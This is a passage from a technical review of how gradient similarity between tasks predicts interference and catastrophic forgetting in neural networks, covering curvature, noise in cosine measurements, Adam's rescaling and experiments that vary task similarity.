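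Being close to the minimum weakens the prediction almost as much. At (1, 0), the positive inner product between these tasks' gradients correctly predicted a fall in A's loss for steps shorter than 0.077. At (0.01, 0), the inner product is still positive, but the prediction holds only for steps shorter than 0.00077.

The inner product becomes negative as the weights move away from A's minimum. At (−0.1, −0.05), A's gradient is (−0.1, −5), and its inner product with B's gradient is −2.6. The conflict therefore becomes visible only after A's loss has started to rise. If B's gradient stays the same for ten steps, A's loss reaches 13. First-order estimates recomputed before each step add up to 11.7, while a single estimate made at the start predicts no change. Gradient similarity is therefore much better for monitoring forgetting that is already under way than for forecasting it from a fully trained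 network.

The same problem affects methods that protect old tasks using their loss gradients, such as the one Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced. Doan and colleagues noted that the tasks the network has learned best have the smallest errors, and so contribute least to the constraint on new updates. A task with zero error gets no protection. Orthogonal gradient descent avoids this by storing the gradients of the network's outputs, which do not vanish when the errors reach zero.

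Under a fixed kernel, the curvature formula and Doan and colleagues' measure are closely related. For a squared loss on examples that the network fits perfectly, ½ Δθᵀ HA Δθ equals half the sum of squared changes in the network's outputs.

In *Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning*, Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested such approximations by training networks on sequences of tasks and comparing forgetting, the actual rise in old-task loss, with estimates made at the old task's solution. With a learning rate of 0.00001, forgetting averaged 0.30, and the average error was 0.43 for the first-order estimate and 0.15 for the estimate that also included curvature. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights moved about seven times as far, forgetting averaged 2.26, and the errors were 2.33 and 1.55. Results varied widely across cases, but in both settings the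 average error of the first-order estimate was at least as large as the forgetting itself. Including curvature reduced the error, but the estimate was still poor at the larger learning rate.

Several methods from 2026 start from the curvature term. *CGaLore* (2026), which adapts speech-recognition models, is based on the direction that agrees most with the new task's gradient while keeping the quadratic rise in the old task's loss below a cap. That direction is the new task's gradient multiplied by the inverse of the old task's Hessian, which shrinks movement in steep directions. CGaLore uses it only to choose the limited set of directions in which the optimizer works. In the two-weight example, multiplying by the inverse Hessian turns (1, 0.5) into (1, 0.005). A step of 0.1 along the new direction would raise A's loss by 0.005 instead of 0.13, and B would keep about 80% of its first-order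 gain.

Curvature is harder to obtain than an inner product, though. According to *PLATE* (2026), the relevant part of the old task's Hessian is generally intractable to compute and hard to approximate reliably without that task's data. Developers may also not know, while training a model, in which direction later fine-tuning will move it (*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2026).

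### Why updates fall on the steep directions

A's loss is steep along only a few of the millions of directions in which a large network's weights can move. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reports that real updates move the weights along those few directions far more than random updates would. A random update would hardly touch them, so it would probably cause little forgetting at a minimum of A's loss.

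The paper measures alignment with a number, α, which is the curvature of the old task's loss along the update divided by the average curvature over all directions. A random update has an α of about 1. Forgetting at a minimum is then approximately

½ × α × average curvature × squared length of the update

Three kinds of image classifier learned ten of the hundred categories in an image dataset, then ten others. Nearly 10% of the update (by squared length) fell on the steepest 0.06% of directions, more than 160 times the share expected by chance. This alignment increased forgetting about a thousandfold. Random updates of the same size caused almost no forgetting.

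The experiment also compared ways of estimating the rise in old-task loss. First-order estimates captured little of it and sometimes predicted a fall. Second-order estimates matched it well early in training on the new task but missed part of it later.

Similar data can't fully explain the alignment, which persisted when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. It also persisted with digit images that had correlations between pixels removed and were then randomly rotated to make the new task. The remaining link between the tasks is the weights learned on the old task.

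The proposed mechanism follows from the layer formula. A layer's gradient combines activations that have passed through all the earlier layers with errors that have passed backwards through all the later ones. Training on the old task, particularly with a penalty on large weights, tends to leave weight matrices that transmit a few directions strongly and suppress the rest. The new task's activations and errors pass through the same matrices, so they end up in those few directions, where the old task's loss is also most sensitive. A layer's own weights do not filter its gradient in this way, so the effect requires at least two layers.

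The paper proves a lower bound on α for networks with only linear layers, at the first step of the new task. The bound grows with depth and shrinks as the old task uses more independent directions. For a network with four square layers, inputs of 784 numbers and an old task that uses at most ten directions, the bound is about 157. With a single layer, alignment stays minimal however many directions the old task uses. This difference limits how far linear regression results, such as those of Evron and colleagues, carry over to deep networks.

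Existing gradient projection methods filter the activations to remove the part of each update that would change a layer's response to old inputs. According to the paper, these methods reduced α from about 1,000 to about 100. They don't filter the backpropagated errors, and this omission matters most in the early layers, where the activations have passed through few matrices or none. The proposed remedy, backGP, also filters the errors.

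With the hundred categories split into ten tasks, adding backGP to one projection method cut average forgetting from 8.4 percentage points of accuracy to 1.4. Final accuracy rose from 82.0% to 86.6%, although accuracy immediately after learning each task fell from 89.6% to 87.9%. Alignment fell, while the size of the updates and the average curvature did not, which is good evidence that the method works by reducing alignment, as proposed.

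The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the alignment. The proof covers only one step, on randomly rotated data, and leaves out the nonlinear units that real networks use. The researchers expect that in later steps new features will weaken the alignment, while a feedback effect will initially strengthen it.

The paper's results also suggest that gradient projection works mostly by avoiding steep directions. The method's designers wanted to avoid conflict with the old task's gradients, but the paper argues that this could prevent only a small part of the forgetting, because the first-order part was so small.

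### When an early inner product stays informative

A positive inner product at the start of a run can predict lasting transfer only if the old task still has substantial error. In the fixed-kernel example, training on B moves A's output by 0.8 in total. A's loss ends up lower than it started only if the output began more than 0.4 too low, because moving the output by twice its error leaves the loss unchanged. If the output began only 0.1 too low, the prediction holds only if training on B stops before it has removed a quarter of B's error.

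The prediction from a negative inner product holds over more steps than the prediction from a positive one. With one example per task, a fixed kernel and small steps, B's error keeps its sign until it reaches zero, so every step on B pushes A's output further in the wrong direction. With many examples, B's individual errors can change sign during training, so this is no longer guaranteed. A negative value measured early in training on A also does not reliably predict what happens after A's loss has reached its minimum, because A's errors have changed by then.

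The run also has to be short enough for the kernel to stay roughly the same. Doan and colleagues measured how much the kernel changed over a sequence of tasks. It stopped changing after the first task on an image dataset split into small tasks of 2,500 examples, but kept changing at a steady rate on the digit datasets.

The results of their own method, which stores output gradients from old tasks and never updates them, are consistent with this. On the small image tasks, it cut forgetting from 22.7 percentage points with ordinary training to 5.4. On rotated digits, it cut forgetting from 29.6 points to 11.7, slightly worse than the 9.9 of a method that recomputes old gradients during training. However, forgetting with the recomputing method was 31.4 points on the small image tasks, more than with ordinary training, so recomputing gradients is not enough on its own.

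How quickly the kernel changes depends on the training method as well as the data. Szolnoky and colleagues tracked the kernel's overall size while training image classifiers on corrupted data. It grew rapidly in networks trained without a safeguard against memorising the noise, and more slowly in networks trained with one. A gradient comparison can therefore remain valid for longer in one run than in another on the same data, so recomputing it during training is safer than assuming it holds for a fixed number of steps.

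## How gradient similarity is measured in a real network

Two people who measure the gradient similarity of the same two tasks in the same network can get different values, and sometimes different signs, because the result depends on several choices. A measurement goes like this:

1. Choose the two losses. LA covers whatever might suffer, and LB is the loss that training will lower.
2. Choose which weights to include.
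3. Choose a point in training and hold the weights fixed there.
4. Draw a batch of examples for each loss and compute each gradient by backpropagation.
5. If the gradients are noisy, repeat with fresh batches, average the gradients for each loss, and compare the two averages.

The cosine depends on which weights are included. Many multi-task networks share most of their layers but give each task its own output layer. These private weights add nothing to the inner product, but they lengthen each gradient and so shrink the cosine. For example, if the gradients on the shared weights are (3, 4) and (4, 3), their cosine is 0.96. If each task also has one private weight with a slope of 5, the cosine falls to 0.48, although the tasks affect each other as before. Du and colleagues avoided this in their image classifiers by measuring the cosine only on the shared convolutional layers.

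### Noise shrinks the cosine

A gradient from a mini-batch is the true gradient plus noise, so the measured gradients are gA + nA and gB + nB. Their inner product has four terms:

gA · gB + gA · nB + nA · gB + nA · nB

The noise averages to zero. If the two batches are independent, the last three terms also average to zero, so the expected inner product is correct. The lengths are not. The average squared length of the measured gradient is ‖gA‖² plus the average squared length of the noise, which is often called the noise energy. Let rA be the noise energy divided by ‖gA‖², and define rB in the same way. Then

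measured cosine ≈ true cosine / √((1 + rA)(1 + rB))

If the noise in each gradient has three times the energy of the signal, both measured gradients are twice their true length, and a true cosine of −0.4 is measured as about −0.1. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) show that when only one gradient is noisy, the true cosine is divided by √(1 + r), where r is the ratio of noise energy to signal energy. They use this result to compare methods of estimating gradients in reinforcement learning.

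The noise energy is inversely proportional to the batch size, as *MaxGNR* (2023) sets out. If r is 3 at a batch size of 32, the same true cosine of −0.4 gives these readings:

| Examples per batch | Noise energy / signal | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | −0.03 |
| 32 | 3 | −0.10 |
| 128 | 0.75 | −0.23 |
| 1,024 | 0.09 | −0.37 |

Cosines from experiments with different batch sizes are therefore not comparable unless the noise is small. The same is true of cosines from different points in the same run, because near a minimum the average gradient shrinks while the differences between examples remain. The ratio r then grows, and the measured cosine drifts towards zero even if the true angle stays the same.

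Noise shrinks the measured cosine toward zero, and averaging many noisy cosines doesn't correct this, because a thousand readings around −0.1 still average to about −0.1. The gradients have to be averaged before the cosine is computed. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) found that cosines changed when gradients were averaged over the batch before being compared, and attributed this to noise averaging out. For Atari games, Du and colleagues used a moving average of the cosine, giving each new reading a weight of 0.001. This smooths out sudden jumps but doesn't correct the shrinkage. They turned the second task off when the average fell below 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the experiment.

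Comparing batches from the same task also gives an estimate of the shrinkage, which can then be removed. Two independent batches from task A have the same true gradient, so their cosine would be 1 without noise. In the example it is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, and it is the same for B. Dividing the measured −0.1 by √(0.25 × 0.25) recovers −0.4. The correction is unstable if these within-task cosines are themselves close to zero. *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (2023) also uses two independent samples, because using one noisy sample twice in a calculation gives a biased result. *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning* (2023) draws two in supervised learning but only one in reinforcement learning, where a second would require going through the whole episode again.

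### How far from zero is far enough?

The cosine between two random vectors with d entries is about zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For a million weights that is 0.001, so a measured cosine of −0.05 looks much too far from zero to be chance.

In a network with a million parameters, a small cosine between two gradients is much weaker evidence that they are related if gradients use only a few of the million possible directions. *How to guess a gradient* (2023) reports that fewer than ten directions taken from the network's activations could be combined into a vector with a cosine of up to 0.5 with the true gradient, while a random set of directions gave 0.1. If gradients effectively vary along 100 directions, unrelated ones will have cosines of around ±0.1.

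How often the measured sign is wrong also depends on the number of directions the noise is spread over. If the true cosine is again −0.4, and noise with three times the energy of the signal is spread evenly over d directions, the measured inner product has a standard deviation of about √(15/d), in units of the product of the true lengths. With a million directions that is 0.004, so the sign is practically always right. With 100 it is 0.39, and about 15% of measurements have the wrong sign. This may explain a result that Du and colleagues found in a small navigation game. When the second task was to imitate a perfect teacher, their rule did worse than always adding the two gradients, which they attributed to noise in the gradients.

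Du and colleagues also considered the objection that cosines must approach zero in networks with many weights. They generated pairs of noisy copies of one vector and showed that the cosine does not fall to zero as the number of dimensions grows. They concluded that the noise cancels and so does not affect the estimate, but it cancels only in the inner product. The noise still makes the vectors longer, which lowers the cosine. With as much noise as signal, the cosine between their copies would settle at 0.5 instead of 1.

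Zero may not be the right baseline for cosine similarity. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) assumes that the gradients of all tasks in a language model share a dominant direction. Under this assumption, ordinary supervised fine-tuning gives even unrelated tasks a positive cosine. In the reinforcement learning method the paper studies, the weights on the sampled answers sum to zero, so the shared direction cancels. A safer baseline is the cosine between presumably unrelated tasks, measured in the same network with the same batch size.

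*PiKE* (2025) observed that task gradients in large language model training are usually aligned or close to orthogonal, but this may not mean that conflict is rare. A shared direction could produce the alignment, and noise could make conflicting gradients look orthogonal. Noise also affects counts of negative cosines. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) reports the percentage of task pairs with a negative cosine in each epoch (one pass through the data). If the true cosines were all zero, noise alone would make this percentage about 50%.

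### Two tasks on the same examples

In many multi-task datasets, each input has a label for every task, so it is natural to compute both gradients on the same batch. The noise in the two gradients is then correlated because, for example, an unusual image produces the same unusual activations for both tasks. As a result, nA · nB no longer averages to zero.

A shared batch can make conflicting gradients appear to agree. Suppose the true cosine is −0.4, the noise energy is three times the signal energy, and the noise vectors have a correlation of 0.5. The noise adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to the inner product, which becomes 1.1 instead of −0.4, and the measured cosine is 1.1/4, or about 0.28. The agreement is real for the loss on that batch, but a step on B would still tend to raise A's loss on new data.

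Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, argue that gradient comparisons reveal how tasks are related only if the tasks share inputs. In a dataset of 1,427 drugs and 27 kinds of side effect, the cosines between the tasks' gradients had a correlation of 0.94 with the correlations between the tasks' labels. They then reduced the share of drugs that the tasks had in common. The match was weak (under 0.25) when that share was below 30% and strong (over 0.65) when it was above 40%.

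Their standard was agreement between labels, but shared noise partly consists of that agreement. They did not use these overlap experiments to test whether a step on one task raised the loss on another. Their stronger claim, that gradients from separate inputs carry no information about the tasks' relationship, cannot be true of interference, because the first-order change in A's loss depends on gA · gB whichever examples the gradients come from. Shared inputs are useful for finding out which labels go together, but independent batches are better for predicting interference.

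### Which weights to include

Large positive and negative terms in an inner product can cancel. A total of 1 might come from terms of 1.5 and −0.5, or from terms of 1,001 and −1,000. The first-order change in the loss is the same in both cases, but in the second a slight change in the step could reverse its sign. Reporting the positive and negative sums separately shows which case applies.

Different layers' contributions to the inner product can also cancel, so the cosine in a single layer may have the wrong sign. The average of the layers' cosines, which Du and colleagues used for Atari "for technical reasons", may have the wrong sign too. Suppose the gradients of objectives A and B both have length 10 in a large layer, where their cosine is −0.1, and length 1 in a small layer, where it is 0.9. The average of the cosines is 0.4, but the inner product over both layers is −10 + 0.9 = −9.1,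 so a short gradient step on B raises A's loss.

The sum should cover only the weights that training will move. This is particularly important with low-rank adapters, which leave a weight matrix W unchanged and train a correction AB, the product of two much thinner matrices. *RETROFIT* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a method for updating malware detectors, keeps a random A frozen and trains only B and, later, a mask over B. The gradient for W includes many directions in which such an adapter cannot move W. The gradient for B is the gradient for W multiplied by the fixed random matrix, so its inner products are only a rough, rescaled estimate of those for W. The estimate gets rougher as the adapter gets thinner.

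### The step the optimizer really takes

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the slope and a running average v of the squared slope, and the weight moves by −η × m/√v (plus a tiny constant in the denominator). The first-order change in A's loss is therefore

change in LA ≈ −η × gA · (m/√v)

Let the gradients of tasks A and B be gA = (4, −1) and gB = (1, 1). Their inner product is 3, so a plain gradient descent step on B with η = 0.01 lowers A's loss by about 0.03. Suppose the first weight has had large gradients in the past, so that √v = (10, 1), and that m = gB. Adam's update is then proportional to (0.1, 1), and its inner product with gA is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. With the same η, this step raises A's loss by about 0.006, because Adam has shrunk the movement in the first weight, where the tasks agree.

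Liu, Saluja and colleagues (2026) prove in *MAdam* that some set of scales can reverse the sign of a positive inner product if and only if the largest scale is at least R times the smallest, where R is the sum of the positive terms divided by the total size of the negative ones. Here R is 4 and the largest scale is 10 times the smallest. For a cosine of c, R is at least (1 + c)/(1 − c), which is 1.2 for a cosine of 0.1 and 19 for a cosine of 0.9. Since Adam's scales routinely span several orders of magnitude, Liu and colleagues conclude that even well-aligned tasks are at risk. But the theorem shows only that a harmful set of scales exists. An actual flip requires the large scales to fall mostly on the weights where the tasks agree, and the proof does not show that this is likely.

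The scales also depend on noise. The average squared slope equals the variance of the slope plus the square of its average, so under Adam a noisy weight moves less than its average slope would suggest. *Affect and Effect* (Peire, Li and Schuller, 2026) uses the same identity to explain why some methods for protecting old tasks mistake noisy weights for important ones. In joint training, v also combines the tasks' gradients, so the size of one task's contribution to the update depends on the others' gradients. *Task-Contribution Dynamics of Adam in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) analyses how this redistributes the contributions from step to step.

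Momentum delays the effect of a new gradient on the update. With the usual setting, m is 90% its previous value and 10% the new gradient. If training switches from A to B without resetting the optimizer, A's gradients still make up more than half the weight in m for the first six steps. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) therefore compares each task's gradient with the optimizer's output rather than with the combined gradient.

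The simplest approach is to record both quantities. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) logs the cosine of a reference gradient with the raw gradient and with Adam's update, and the difference between the two cosines. To score thousands of possible training examples, *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) estimates the scales in a warm-up phase, then freezes them and ignores momentum, so each score is an inner product with every term divided by its scale.

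Papers differ on how much this matters. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), which traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples, found that using the wrong optimizer in the calculation caused more error than any other configuration choice. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) predicts that Adam changes the ranking or sign mainly where the competing contributions are of similar size, and argues that raw gradients remain mostly useful for selecting data. It also shows that weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, adds the same amount to every candidate's score and so cannot change their order. These positions are compatible because selecting data requires only a roughly correct ranking, while predicting whether a particular step does harm requires the correct sign.

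### What it costs

Comparing two tasks takes two backward passes and enough memory for two gradients. Comparing individual examples is much harder because each example has its own gradient. At four bytes per weight, one gradient of a model with a billion weights takes 4 gigabytes, so the gradients of a thousand examples take 4 terabytes.

The factorised form of each layer's share, activations times errors, avoids most of this, because the full gradients never have to be formed. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) calls this the "ghost dot-product" and computes the inner products of all pairs in a batch with a single backward pass. For text, each example has activations and errors at T token positions, and the method compares two T × T tables. This saves memory when 2T² is smaller than the number of weights in the layer. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it saves memory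 for texts of 1,024 tokens but not 4,096. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library, estimates how much computation each route needs and picks the one that needs less for each layer.

Dividing by Adam's scales breaks the factorised form, because every weight has a different scale. If the scales are frozen and A is the only reference task, one can avoid this problem by dividing A's gradient by the scales once, storing the result as a matrix, and multiplying it by each training example's errors on one side and activations on the other.

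Random projection compresses each gradient to k numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves inner products. The error in a cosine near zero is about 1/√k, or 0.016 for k = 4,096, so weak conflicts can't be distinguished from this error. *Traceprop* (2026) builds the projections from activations and errors that training already computes. *Bergson* (2026) can store gradients on disk for repeated use, or compare each gradient with a fixed set of queries as it is computed, which needs little storage and no compression.

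### Taking a trial step instead

The change in loss that these methods estimate can also be measured directly. Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, did this to choose which old examples a network should rehearse. For each new batch, they took a trial step on that batch alone, computed the loss on 50 randomly chosen stored examples before and after, and picked the ones whose loss rose most. They then restored the original weights and trained the network on the new batch and the chosen examples together.

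On an image dataset split into five tasks, with 100 stored images per class, choosing stored images by their interference after a trial step gave a final accuracy of 47.6%, compared with 41.3% for random rehearsal, and reduced forgetting from 23.3 to 17.4 percentage points. With 20 stored images per class, forgetting was about the same for both methods. The experiment did not include choosing images by gradient similarity, so it shows that one-step interference is a useful signal, but not that a trial step measures interference better than an inner product does.

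A trial step changes the network's weights, so the measured change in loss includes the curvature term. The step can use the actual optimizer, though Aljundi and colleagues used a plain gradient step. The losses before and after the step come from the same old examples, so much of the sampling noise cancels. But each result holds for only one step size, and if the step is very short, rounding error can hide the change in loss.

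Which method takes less computation depends on whether there are more old examples or new ones to test. One trial step shows how a single new batch affects any number of old examples, with no per-example gradients. Finding which of 10,000 new examples would harm one old task would take 10,000 trial steps, and inner products require far less computation.

Aljundi and colleagues also tried comparing the loss after the trial step with the lowest loss the network had recorded on that example. An old example whose loss has risen gradually over many steps then ranks highly even if the trial step adds little. On validation data, this version worked better than the plain before-and-after difference for the digit tasks but worse for the harder images.

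## Experiments that vary the similarity of two tasks on purpose

To check whether gradient similarity detects conflict, a researcher needs pairs of tasks whose relation is known in advance. The researcher can start with two identical tasks and change the second step by step until it is the opposite of the first. In small networks, the cosine between the two tasks' gradients is positive when the tasks are identical and negative when they are opposite, as expected. Between these extremes, the cosine poorly predicts how much the network will forget, and in several experiments the tasks of intermediate similarity cause the most forgetting.

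### From identical targets to opposite ones

In *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, Ibrahim (2026) built a series of this kind for simulated electrical circuits. The inputs are the voltages set at two nodes, and the output is the voltage at a third. The trainable weights determine how well each connection conducts. Most of the circuits had 40 nodes.

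In task A, the output should be 1 when the input voltages are (1, 0), and 0 when they are (0, 1). In task B, the two targets are s and 1 − s, with s set to 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0. Task B is identical to task A at s = 1 and has the targets reversed at s = 0.

Ibrahim measured the cosine between the two tasks' gradients at several points during training on A, then trained on B and recorded the change in A's loss. At s = 1, the gradients were aligned and A's loss stayed the same or fell slightly. At s = 0, the gradients pointed in opposite directions and forgetting was greatest. In a typical run with 300 steps on each task, A's loss rose from 0.081 to 0.494.

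For the values of s in between, the cosine varied widely. Ibrahim attributes this partly to one gradient being small when the circuit is near a compromise between the tasks. The circuit's physics explains it more fully. Every node is at 1 when both inputs are at 1, and the effects of the two inputs add up, so the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) always sum to 1. The circuit therefore has only one free number, its output h for the input (1, 0). A's loss is (1 − h)² and B's loss is (h − s)². Both gradients are multiples of the gradient of h, so their cosine is 1 if h is below s and −1 if h is above s.

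In the typical run, training on A raised h from about 0.36 to about 0.72. With s = 0.5, the gradient cosine would have been 1 at the start and −1 at the end. At any checkpoint, h has passed s in some circuits but not in others, so the cosines vary.

The same formulas show that forgetting can differ fourfold when the cosine is the same. Once the circuit has learned A well, h is close to 1, and the cosine is −1 for both s = 0.5 and s = 0. If the circuit then learns B completely, h ends at s and A's loss ends at (1 − s)², which is 0.25 for s = 0.5 and 1 for s = 0.

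Ibrahim also tried 20 different second tasks with random targets on each of ten circuits. Forgetting correlated with the initial gradient cosine at −0.691 and with the difference between B's two targets at −0.935. In this circuit, the difference between the targets determines where h ends up, while the cosine gives only the direction h first moves. Ibrahim concludes that gradient overlap is a "local diagnostic" of conflict, not a complete theory of forgetting.

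Forgetting also increased with the number of training steps. With the reversed task, average forgetting in circuits of 40 nodes was 0.205 after 300 steps per task, 0.522 after 1,000 and 0.779 after 3,000. Results were similar in circuits with up to 320 nodes. The circuits that forgot little had not yet learned task B, whose loss was 0.195 after 300 steps and 0.013 after 3,000.

### Related and unrelated images

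Du and colleagues could not set the similarity of their image tasks directly, so they estimated it. They sampled 400 pairs of classes from the ImageNet dataset and scored each pair by how far apart the classes were in the dataset's tree of labels and by how differently a trained network represented their images. They then chose three pairs that were close on both scores, such as trimaran and catamaran, and three that were distant on both, such as hotpot and slot machine. The main task was to detect one class in a pair, and the second task was to detect the other.

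When an 18-layer network trained on both tasks together, the cosine similarity between their gradients was higher for the near pairs and mostly negative for the far pairs. This is the expected order, but six pairs from the two extremes of similarity are an easy test. In the far pairs, the second task lowered test accuracy on the main task throughout the run. In the near pairs, it sped up early learning but made little difference to the final accuracy.

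Du and colleagues' rule, which ignores the second task's gradient when the cosine is negative, eventually brought the far pairs back to single-task accuracy. But the cosine did poorly as an early warning here, because the rule began to block the harmful task only at around step 15,000. Du and colleagues suggested that the cosine estimates were noisy, and noted that the rule is designed to prevent the worst outcomes, not to get the most out of the second task.

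In their next test, the main task was to recognise handwritten digits, and the second was to recognise the same digits rotated by a fixed angle. These are the average test errors on the main task over ten runs, in percent:

| Rotation | Main task alone | Summed loss | Cosine rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.14 | 2.19 | 2.11 |
| 45° | 2.15 | 2.36 | 2.10 |
| 90° | 2.17 | 2.41 | 2.26 |
| 135° | 2.11 | 2.50 | 2.37 |
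| 180° | 2.20 | 2.23 | 2.21 |

Rotation has no effect on training with the main task alone, so the differences within that column are chance, and gaps of less than about 0.1 between columns mean little. Adding the second task did the most harm at 135° and almost none at 180°, so the harm did not grow steadily with the rotation. The rule removed all of the harm at 45° but only a third of it at 135°. The remaining harm must have come from steps where the measured cosine was zero or positive, because the rule discards the second task's gradient when the cosine is negative. Du and colleagues reported errors for this test but no cosines, so the test is evidence about the rule more than about the indicator.

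The rule did best in a small navigation game, where a second task was useful at first and harmful later. A teacher program learned to find rewards of 5 and 10 points on a 15 × 15 grid. Du and colleagues then removed the 10-point rewards and trained a new program on the changed grid, with imitating the teacher as the second task. The average scores after 10,000 steps, over 1,000 pairs of grids, were slightly above 1 point for training on the rewards alone, 0 for imitation alone, 1 for adding the two gradients, and 3 for the cosine rule. Imitation alone scored 0 because imitating the teacher led the program to places that no longer held a reward.

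The same pattern appeared when a network learned the Atari games Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man with a teacher that knew only Breakout. Adding the imitation gradient without scaling improved one game at the expense of the other, while scaling it by the cosine let the network learn both. That result is an average over only three runs.

### Why forgetting can be worst in the middle

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) report two experiments with seemingly contradictory results about whether similar tasks cause more forgetting. A network that had learned to tell apart two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when it next learned two other objects than when it learned two animals. But when the first task included two animals and two objects, learning two more objects did more damage to the object classes than to the animal classes. If lower gradient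 similarity meant more forgetting, one might expect the least related tasks to do the most harm, which fits only the first result.

Ramasesh and colleagues attributed the difference to what the network learned from the first task. A network trained only on objects has not been trained to represent animals differently, so both second tasks use much the same features, and the task whose images are less like those in the first task harms first-task performance more. A network that has learned to separate animals from objects uses different features for them, so later training on objects mostly preserves its performance on animals.

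One experiment varied task similarity by mixing images and labels from an unrelated second task with those from the first in different proportions. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate mixtures. A separate experiment froze a small network's features, rotated the second task's features away from the first task's, and trained only the final layer. With a large rotation, the network forgot very little, although the final layer's weights still changed substantially.

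These results fit the gradient account, because the inner product of two loss gradients depends on the output errors as well as on the kernel. When only the final layer trains, the kernel is the inner product of the two inputs' feature vectors. If the tasks share no features, the gradients are orthogonal even when the answers contradict each other. If the tasks share both features and answers, the errors tend to have the same sign and the gradients agree. The gradients conflict strongly only when the tasks share features but require contradictory answers. As a second task changes from unrelated to identical, the feature overlap grows while the disagreement between answers shrinks, so the damage is greatest at intermediate similarity. Ramasesh and colleagues measured accuracy, not gradient cosines, so the link to gradients rests on this reasoning.

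Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, worked out the two effects separately for a linear network. Let a be the correlation between the input features of the two tasks, and b the correlation between their readouts, the mappings that turn features into answers. After the network has learned task A and then task B, its average error on A, as a fraction of an untrained network's error, is

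a² × (a² − 2ab + 1)

| Feature correlation a | Unrelated readouts (b = 0) | b = 0.5 | Identical readouts (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network forgets nothing about task A if the two tasks share no features, but if their features are identical and their readouts unrelated, its error on A ends up twice that of an untrained network. For a fixed readout similarity b, forgetting peaks at an intermediate feature similarity a only if b is above about 0.94. If a and b rise together from 0 to 1, however, forgetting equals a²(1 − a²), which is zero at both ends and peaks at 0.25 when a = 0.71. Mixing the images and labels of two tasks also changes both similarities at once, which is probably why Ramasesh and colleagues found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity.

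Hiratani tested the formula's main prediction on handwritten digits. Shuffling the pixels between tasks, which changes the features, preserved most of the network's performance on the old task, but changing the mapping from features to answers pushed that performance below chance.

### What happens while the second task is being learned

In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) studied networks whose features change during training. A "student" network with two hidden units learned to reproduce the outputs of one "teacher" network and then those of another. The cosine between the teachers' input weights set how similar the tasks were. The student used the same hidden units for both tasks but new output weights for the second. Lee and colleagues derived equations for the student's error throughout training, and simulations matched them closely.

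Forgetting was again worst at intermediate similarity, but it developed differently at the two extremes. With unrelated teachers, the student forgot nothing at first and a small amount later. With identical teachers, it forgot quickly at first, because the new output weights still had to be learned, and then largely recovered. The identical task would therefore have looked like one of the most harmful if forgetting had been measured right after the switch. Any one-step indicator has this problem, even an exact one.

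Lee and colleagues also trained much wider networks in which they could vary feature similarity and readout similarity separately. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when the two were about equal. In Hiratani's model, forgetting was worst when the features were similar and the readouts were not. The output weights may explain the difference. Hiratani's network uses the same output weights for both tasks, so different readouts conflict directly, while Lee and colleagues gave each task its own output weights.

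*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) proposes a mechanism for the peak in the two-unit student. The student can learn the second task by retraining the unit that learned the first one or by using the other unit, which is still nearly inactive. If the tasks are partly similar, retraining the old unit helps but isn't enough, so the student partly retrains it and also uses the other unit. This combination interferes most with the first task.

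### Predicting forgetting from the data

The formulas so far depend on artificial tasks with known correlations. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2025) develops a theory whose quantities can be computed from any two datasets. In physics, an order parameter is a single number that summarises the state of a large system. Here, the order parameters summarise how two tasks are related.

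For a very wide network that uses the same output weights for all tasks, a simplified version of the theory gives

forgetting = 2 × (relevant-feature similarity − rule similarity)

A task's rule is the set of output weights the network would learn from that task alone. Relevant-feature similarity measures how much of the two rules lies in feature directions that both tasks use. Rule similarity measures how well the rules agree along those directions. If both are 0.5, the tasks share features and use them in the same way, so there is no forgetting. If relevant-feature similarity is 0.5 and rule similarity is 0, forgetting is 1, which is as bad as always outputting zero.

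Shan and colleagues tested the formula on tasks made from photographs with random labels. They controlled how many images the tasks shared, how many of the shared images mattered for the answer, and how many labels were flipped between tasks. The formula predicted forgetting accurately. The overall overlap between the tasks' inputs had no effect on its own, so two tasks can share many images without conflict if those images are irrelevant to the answers. The formula also held on standard sequences of image tasks, for networks with one to nine hidden layers.

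Forgetting over a longer sequence of tasks can differ from forgetting over a pair. Among tasks that caused little forgetting at first, forgetting reached its maximum quickly when the tasks were similar, but kept building up slowly over many tasks when they were dissimilar.

For networks with separate output weights for each task, the theory gives a threshold. It depends on the load, which is the number of training examples per task divided by the number of hidden units in a layer. The theory assumes a very strong penalty on changing the shared weights. If the load is below 1, the new output weights alone can fit task B, so the shared weights stay put and the network forgets nothing. If it is above 1, the shared weights have to change, and what follows depends on whether the load exceeds

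threshold = 1 / similarity²

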